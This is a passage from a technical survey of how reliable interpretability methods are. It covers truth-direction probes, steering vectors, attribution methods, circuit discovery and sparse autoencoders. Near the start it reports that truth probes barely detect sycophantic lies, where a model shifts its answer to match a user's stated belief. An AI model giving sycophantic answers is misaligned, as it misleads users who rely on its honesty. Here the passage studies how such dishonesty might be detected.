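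Ying's group found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) generally worked on the others. The same probes barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them. The group takes this as evidence that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on separate datasets fail to find it.

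Azizian's group found that training on a mixture of tasks didn't help, but they left the target task out of the mixture, while Ying's group included it. That difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. When Azizian's group trained a probe on all the tasks, it did about as well as one made by adding up the separate probes' weights. A joint probe may therefore be a sum of several narrow directions, a possibility that Ying's group also raises. Its success is then only weak evidence for one general representation of truth, and gives little reason to expect the probe to catch a new kind of lie.

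Some failures come from shortcuts in the training data that researchers can remove, such as differences in length or phrasing that can exist between correct and incorrect answers. Bhandari's group added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to classify whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with either label, so its length could no longer help. Trained on one set of trivia questions, these probes beat conventional ones in five of six tests on new datasets, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74. They also used activations from a different token position, which may account for part of the gain.

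Probes can score higher on simpler material. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports held-out AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 in two large models for truth probes trained on four datasets of 400 examples each.

### Does the model use the direction?

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations, for example by deleting the direction, and see whether the output changes. In the worked example, deleting the first coordinate leaves a perfect copy of the label in the second, so the output might not change even if the model had been using the first. This is why *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. A new probe trained after the deletion would show whether the information was still there.

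The other method, steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. It can change behaviour reliably, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors produce equivalent behaviour. A change in behaviour therefore shows that adding this direction affects the model, but not that the concept lies along this direction rather than another.

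Ying's group steered an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, or the ratio itself by about 5 per cent. The general direction, which detected falsehood most widely, made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It lowered the logarithm by 0.07, perhaps because it mixed facts with sycophancy.

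## Input attribution: which words or pixels get the credit

Attribution scores each word or pixel of an input by how much it contributed to one output. That contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so every score depends on a comparison. Two attributions can therefore disagree because they use different comparisons, even if both calculations are correct.

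### Gradients and baselines

The simplest method is gradient saliency. If f(x) is the network's score for a class, the saliency of input element j is

∂f(x)/∂x_j

The partial derivative of the score with respect to input element j is how fast the score changes when that element changes slightly and everything else stays the same. For an image, these derivatives for all the pixels make up a saliency map.

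A gradient can miss an input that matters. Suppose that f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although without the input the score would be 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line that runs to the actual input from a reference input, the baseline b:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

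With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the credit is 2 × ½ = 1. The credits of all the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

Researchers choose a baseline, such as a black image or a silent recording, to represent the absence of the input. This choice can determine the attribution. One example is the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where f = 1.

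| Baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. On the line from (0, 0), x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the derivative averages ½. On the line from (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1, so x₁ gets a credit of 1, and x₂ gets none because it never changes. Starting from (1, 0) reverses the two credits.

Each row is correct for a different question. The first row divides the credit when both inputs switch on together. The second gives what x₁ adds when x₂ is already on, and the third gives what x₂ adds when x₁ is already on. "The importance of x₁" doesn't specify the baseline, much as "the conductance of this molecule" doesn't specify the contacts. But a researcher can state the baseline exactly and reuse it, which chemists can't do with the arrangement of atoms in a contact.

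### Maps that survive random weights

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

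Plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

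With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one picture was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The formula explains much of this. Its factor x_j − b_j doesn't depend on the network, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero credit whatever the weights are. On handwritten digits with a black background, the shape of the digit therefore stays visible in the map. Part of the finding comes from the input, as it does with probes on random networks.

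Later work narrowed the conclusion about guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different for a random network. In an image with only one object, a map that traces the object's edges can look like a correct explanation. Another follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to random weights.

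### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image. They took 512 correctly classified photographs and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 (values usually run from 0 to 255). The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. This was true for gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a larger effect, and one moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

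Counting exact pixels is a strict test. The random changes mainly affected small areas of the maps and left their overall shape much the same. The designed changes are stronger evidence of fragility, but someone has to make them on purpose.

The instability comes from the curvature of the network's function. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear function has H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes it from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). The two inputs are tied at the first point, and x₂ ranks above x₁ at the second. Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of their own maps, which correctly give the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and they attribute the fragility to the network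 rather than the method.

### Different methods on the same prediction

Practitioners often run several methods on one prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. The group then compared six methods on four datasets. The six included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages the effect of one input feature over many combinations of the others.

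On a classifier of news topics, the group compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of these words held the same position in both rankings. This measure is strict, since the texts averaged about 44 words and two random rankings would match in only about 2 per cent of positions. If order is ignored, random rankings would share a quarter of their top 11 words, while plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, one of the better-matched pairs, shared 61 per cent.

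Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. On tables of data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A linear function shows why. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), so x₁ ranks first because a small change in it has more effect. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives (3, 10), so x₂ ranks first because it accounts for more of the total. Nearly all the data scientists accepted that scores from different methods aren't comparable, yet they still expected the rankings to match, which is a mistake even for a linear model.

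The size of the scored unit may matter too. For images, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The methods differed as well as the units, so this comparison can't separate their effects. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between methods, 86 per cent of the responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

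The choice of method can change which model's explanations seem more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three kinds of network to classify chest X-rays and compared an early checkpoint of each with a later one. They used only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both checkpoints. The table gives the overlap between the areas highlighted at the early and late checkpoints for two methods related to GradCAM. An overlap of 1 means the areas are identical.

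| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable of the three networks with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is second, but the two swap places with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Still, a developer could present either InceptionV3 or DenseNet201 as the most stable by reporting only one method.

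### Retrained classifiers and the average map

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much maps change when the same kind of network is retrained. For each set-up, they trained 30 image classifiers with different random starting weights and computed each network's map for the same images. For each image, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between networks. A ratio below 1 means the variation is larger than the part the networks have in common.

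For plain gradients, the average ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across datasets and architectures. For ResNet18, the ratio also depended on the method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 images | Imagenette images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

A low ratio doesn't make SHAP a bad method. Woerl and colleagues suggest that the results of a method that picks out exactly what one network relies on may vary more, because the networks rely on different things. In their maps of a dog, some of the variation seemed to arise because the networks focused on different features of it. The random starting weights caused only part of the variation. When all the networks started from the same weights and only the other random choices in training varied, the ratio for gradients rose from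 0.69 to 0.83.

Averaging attribution maps over n independently trained networks reduces the noise by a factor of √n, as with repeated molecular junctions. Averaging over 50 networks would therefore raise the signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold, from 0.59 to about 4.2.

Whether the average map is useful depends on what a researcher wants to explain. A pathologist who wants to learn which tissue features predict a tumour's growth is using the networks to study tumours, and should prefer the average. An auditor who has to explain one deployed network can't use it, because the average over 50 other networks may describe none of them. For example, if half the networks rely on a dog's ears and half on its coat, the average map highlights both, even though no network relies on both. Averaging also doesn't remove anything that all the networks share, such as the limits of their architecture or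 of the gradient itself.

Retrained networks can differ by more than a shift of focus. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and classified their patch-level explanations as aligned, inverted or unexplainable. In one configuration, training on the same data with three different seeds produced one network of each kind. Averaging over the three would hide this difference.

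Correlated inputs make some of this disagreement unavoidable. If two inputs are always equal in the data, equally good models can rely on either one, just as equally accurate probes can point in different directions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. Equally good models rank the two inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that puts one above the other must either change with the model or be wrong about some models. Ranking the inputs as tied avoids both problems, but the ranking is then incomplete.

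Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Averaging over at least 25 models brought the rate of flips below 1 per cent, but it left interchangeable inputs tied. A tie seems right, since the data give no reason to prefer either input.

Méloux and colleagues see the instability of attributions as a problem of identifiability, in which the evidence fits several explanations equally well. That describes correlated inputs but not baseline dependence, because integrated gradients has exactly one value once the researcher has fixed the network, the input and the baseline.

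### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a single attribution score. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, in the sense that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and linear. Linearity means that if f is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the two properties can't coexist, which is a misreading.)

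The theorem concerns a user who sees the score for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the network near x, for example that raising the input raises the output or that it lowers it. It assumes that the input can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour near x, networks with that behaviour there and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

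Call the test's sensitivity the chance that it detects the second hypothesis when that is true, and its specificity the chance that it keeps the first when that is true, both in the worst case over the possible networks. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which meets the limit on what any rule based on the score can guarantee.

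A function of one input shows the idea behind the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. The function f(x) = x has a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1. A second function rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = ½, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Raising the input slightly above 1 raises the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second. Both functions have a score of 1, because the score depends only on the values at 0 and 1, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any score.

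The theorem covers the worst case, so it leaves open whether scores mislead on networks that people actually train. The group tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks from different seeds on each. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. A baseline with every input at its minimum generally worked better than one with every input at zero, though nobody could have known that in advance.

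### Attribution for a stated question

The best defence of attribution comes from the same paper, in which Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient separates sensitive networks from insensitive ones without error for small enough changes to one input. Integrated gradients correctly divides f(x) − f(b) among the inputs along a straight line from a stated baseline b. Both methods are sound for these questions, but users go wrong when they treat the results as answers to broader ones.

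This defence has a drawback, because the narrow question may not be the one that matters. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. The effect of a tiny change in income doesn't answer that, and neither does dividing the credit relative to an average applicant. The direct way to find out is to raise the income and run the model again.

Rerunning the model to test one input takes little computation, but testing many inputs together takes much more. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one input can move the output by 1 per cent. By the paper's formula, n random trials have a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting such an effect, which is 92 per cent for five trials. For ten inputs varied together, the same approach needs about 20,000 trials. Attribution is still useful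 for suggesting which inputs to test, but the answer should come from the trials.

### Language and speech models that give the same answers

In *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) examines whether text models that behave alike also have similar explanations. Loncour treats models as functionally equivalent if their accuracies don't differ significantly and they give the same labels to the texts under study. This rules out different predictions as the obvious reason for different explanations, but the models may still compute their answers in different ways.

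Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pre-trained language model for each task, using different seeds, and selected equivalent ones. They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the output score among the words. To measure stability, they correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and random scores give about 0.

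In the easiest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name decided the class. Stability was close to 1, and shuffling the words lowered it only slightly. The group then replaced "James" with random words, so the second class was the one without "John". All the models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7.

This is probably because the method can credit only words in the text, and the evidence for this class was the absence of a word. It would help to use the same sentence with "John" in it as a baseline. Integrated gradients would then give all the credit to the word in that position, since nothing else differs.

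Stability also differed between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. The group suspects that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary accounts for the difference, but the tasks also differed in language and text length. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), an earlier paper on French news, considered a simpler model built on linguistic features to get more stable explanations, but that model was less accurate than the language model. The language models in these studies are all small classifiers that started from shared pre-trained weights, so their explanations may agree more than those of models trained from scratch. They are also very different from the large models that write whole answers.

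Speech is a harder test because a few seconds of sound contain tens of thousands of values. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model with nine seeds on several tasks, with accuracy of at least 99 per cent on all of them. For each pair of seeds, they measured how many of the top-scoring 20 per cent of input elements the two models shared. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 20 per cent. Integrated gradients was usually the most reliable method, but its overlap was below 50 per cent for most tasks.

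When the task was to recognise a spoken command, agreement was much higher if the group altered whole words in the recording and measured the effect. Adding up fine-grained scores over each word afterwards didn't bring the same improvement, so the gain came from testing words as units, not from reporting the results more coarsely. Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable combination of method and input for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender. The cues for those tasks are probably spread over the whole recording, so equally accurate models can rely on different ones.

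## Circuits: which internal connections carry a behaviour

Researchers can look for circuits by changing one value inside the network and letting the rest of the computation run as usual, just as they can check an attribution by changing the input and rerunning the model. Each experiment gives an exact result, but the results vary from prompt to prompt. The final circuit therefore depends on how researchers average the results and how many connections they keep.

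### Activation patching

Circuit researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. An edge joins each component to every later component that receives its output. By this definition, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many of these studies use, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small subset of these edges.

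*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and stores every activation. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The books on the table", which removes the cue for a singular verb. The third uses the clean prompt again but gives one edge its value from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything after that edge, and the researcher measures how much the output changes. The example prompts come from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which measures the output as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural ones.

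For one pair of prompts, the score that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give to an edge e is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, M_e is the value on the edge and Y is the output measure. If Y is 0.6 in the clean run and 0.4 after patching, the score is −0.2. Researchers usually rank edges by the absolute value of the score.

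Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the edge. Researchers can also put a clean value into a corrupted run, which tests whether the edge is enough to restore the behaviour. The results can differ because networks contain backups. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes contribute more, so an edge that normally carries the behaviour can get a low score in the first test.

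The score also depends on the corrupted prompt, just as integrated gradients depends on the baseline. When Méloux's group corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's input vectors, the selected circuit changed with the strength of the noise.

### Gradient approximations

Exact scores are expensive. They take two runs for every edge and every prompt, by Méloux's count, so 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small would need about 65 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the edges for a prompt with two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. It uses the approximation

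S(e, x, x′) ≈ [M_e(x′) − M_e(x)] · ∂Y/∂M_e

with the gradient taken at the clean prompt. This would be exact if the output changed in proportion to the edge's value. Otherwise EAP, like gradient saliency, can miss an edge that matters. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

Wu's group found an error that remains in EAP-IG. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value, as if the value changed at a steady rate. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 2, and the output rises by the same amount until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the value passes 1 after a tenth of the steps, the average gradient is 0.1 and the score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, although the output has changed by 1. The group's alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in value during that step and adds the results, which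 gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.

The group then drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and found a circuit for each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, so some of the instability is measurement error that a better method can remove.

### How selection amplifies noise

Some of the variation is real, however. Méloux's group computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. An edge can matter more for one sentence than for another. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

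Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but selecting edges can magnify what is left. Suppose three edges have average scores of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30, and the circuit consists of the top two. If a new sample of prompts raises the lowest score to 0.32, that edge replaces the one with 0.31. The scores have hardly changed, but the old and new circuits now share only one edge out of three. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit, is ⅓ rather than the 1 that identical circuits would score.

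Such a swap could easily happen with ordinary sample sizes. If each score's standard deviation is half its mean and the scores vary independently, averaging over 100 prompts puts the 0.31 and 0.30 edges in the wrong order about 32 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 1,260 prompts, or about 5,000 if the standard deviation equals the mean. With 32,491 edges, some will probably lie close to any cut-off researchers choose. There is no agreed cut-off, just as there are no agreed rules for keeping break-junction traces.

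### Circuits from resampled data

To measure the overlap, Méloux's group used three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and has to supply the other name. In subject–verb agreement, it chooses a singular or plural verb, and in greater-than, it completes a span of years with a year later than the first. The group tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained further to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B is about ten times larger than GPT-2 small.

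For each combination, the group made 100 bootstrap resamples, which are random samples of the original prompts with repeats allowed. It used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each resample, then compared every pair of circuits. The table gives the mean Jaccard index and, in brackets, the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's. The group gives no greater-than result for GPT-2 small.

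| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

The overall mean was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations reaches it: GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, with perfect overlap. When the group varied the method's settings for that combination, nearly every setting gave a circuit with a single edge, so the perfect overlap probably means only that the same edge came top every time.

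Replacing a single edge also lowers the Jaccard index more in a small circuit than in a large one. The Llama circuits for IOI had about seven edges, and replacing one edge in seven gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below 0.8.

The circuit errors are a bigger problem for interpreting the table. On IOI and subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 to 80 per cent of prompts. They explain the behaviour poorly, and there is little reason to expect poor explanations to agree with each other. The group takes the results to mean that circuits are less stable in larger models, but the larger models' circuits were also less accurate. The greater-than task is better evidence of instability, because the overlap was low even though the error was only 21 per cent.

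Newly generated prompts gave a mean overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Both are surprisingly high, since resampling only reuses prompts from the original dataset and should change the circuit no more than new prompts do. The basic Llama model's error on IOI was also much higher with resampling (0.66) than with new prompts (0.15). The experiments probably differed in more than the source of the prompts, so I wouldn't conclude that circuits are more stable under rewording than under resampling.

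Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-trained Llama on IOI, one variant of the method gave a circuit that overlapped with the most typical of seven circuits by only 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. But neither circuit matched the full model on more than a third of prompts. On greater-than, the group varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and a few appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. The circuits may therefore share a stable core that the Jaccard index obscures by counting every edge equally.

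### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task, taking every setting from published software. About half of them produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. The seed, which only determined the choice of prompts, made almost no difference.

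Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.001 with one that has 10,000. About 18 per cent of all pairs were of this kind. But among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still differed in whether the behaviour lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

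Low overlap between circuits need not mean that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou's group studied a copying task in five models of the Pythia family. Each prompt contains a random series of words followed by the beginning of the same series, and the model has to supply the next word. The group extracted 75 circuits, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. Even for circuits from the same frequency range, extracted with freshly drawn words, mean overlap ranged from 0.385 to 0.795 across the models.

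Circuits found with words from one frequency range still mostly worked on words from the others, though in the largest model, circuits found with common words got only 72 per cent right on rarer ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared across most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those networks differed in function as well as structure.

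Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable. Two of them were hardly more likely than chance to be right on the same prompts, with an agreement of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges and were right about half the time, close to guessing between two names. But agreement was also low for larger and more accurate circuits, so guessing can't fully explain the result. The two studies also used different tasks, and Mahale mixed many methods, while Bayat Makou's main experiments used one.

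In some cases the model does use different connections for what people regard as one task. Wu's group found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. An average over both groups would depend on the mix of templates, however many prompts were used.

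### Several perfect circuits in one small network

If several circuits are equally good, even exact scores and unlimited data can't single one out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The group ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 got every answer right.

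The group then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR can be built in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps. On average, 535.8 such interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

The group also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that responded to changes in their values as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

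Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad enough to count a circuit and a copy with one harmless extra connection as incompatible, so the totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But the finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly doesn't depend on these totals.

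As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

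These networks are tiny compared with language models, where nobody can list all the circuits. Circuits found in a language model may be unstable because several explanations are equally good, but sampling noise and approximation error can also cause instability. Neither affects the XOR network. Repeating the analysis more carefully would only find the same 85 circuits, so a researcher who wants a single answer needs another criterion. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them down to one in these experiments.

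### Leaving out borderline components

When the instability comes from borderline scores, researchers can report only the components that survive repeated analysis. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scores the edges once, prunes the graph with nine combinations of thresholds and keeps the edges that survive all nine. The nine circuits had a mean overlap of only 0.33 in one language model and 0.35 in another. The surviving edges seem to matter. When Parekh transplanted the activations of their components from one prompt into another, the output shifted towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random components.

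*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, finds a circuit from the remaining examples and repeats this 1,000 times. In the main image experiments, a component is certified as part of the circuit if more than 95 per cent of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95 per cent leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out of the final circuit.

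In the earlier example, nearly every run would select the edge with a score of 0.50, while the edges with scores of 0.31 and 0.30 would keep swapping ranks. The method would abstain on both and return a circuit with one edge. That circuit is stable, but it omits the second edge that a standard top-two selection would include, and that edge may matter almost as much as its inclusion would suggest.

 

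The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset. With 99.9 per cent confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree, p is the probability of deleting an example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, τ = 0.90 and p = 0.99 extend the guarantee to 50 changes, but each run then keeps an average of only one of the 100 prompts.

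On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, certified circuits were 95 per cent accurate with 34 per cent of the network's channels, while uncertified ones were 83 per cent accurate with 70 per cent. However, the group tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. This may be why the circuits beat the full network, which scored 78 per cent. The language results don't have this problem. On IOI, certified and uncertified circuits were both perfectly accurate, but the certified ones had 58 per cent fewer edges.

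Anani and colleagues tested stability by repeating the certification with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes. The mean overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux's group found, but 0.973 and 0.561 measure different things. Méloux's group changed the dataset between repeats, while the certification test kept the original images and changed only which examples the 1,000 runs deleted. With that many runs, the share of runs that select a borderline component is accurate to within a percentage point or two, so a high overlap is unsurprising. Anani's group gives no figure for uncertified circuits in this test.

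A harder test was to find the circuits again from different sets of images, such as objects in unusual surroundings. Certified circuits generally still overlapped more than uncertified ones, although both varied widely on one set. None of these tests retrained the network. The 40 seeds changed only the analysis, so the 0.973 does not show whether a retrained network would have the same circuit, or even attention heads with the same roles.

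## Sparse autoencoder features across training seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features starting from random weights, so the dictionary can change with the seed. Circuit researchers instead select from connections that the model already has.

### Matching features from two dictionaries

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a list of activations h, they compute

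z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes z, which has one entry per feature, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder is the weighted sum from the first section plus a constant b_dec, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions in the dictionary D. Standard SAEs need the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to keep most features inactive. In the TopK design, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so training only needs to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖².

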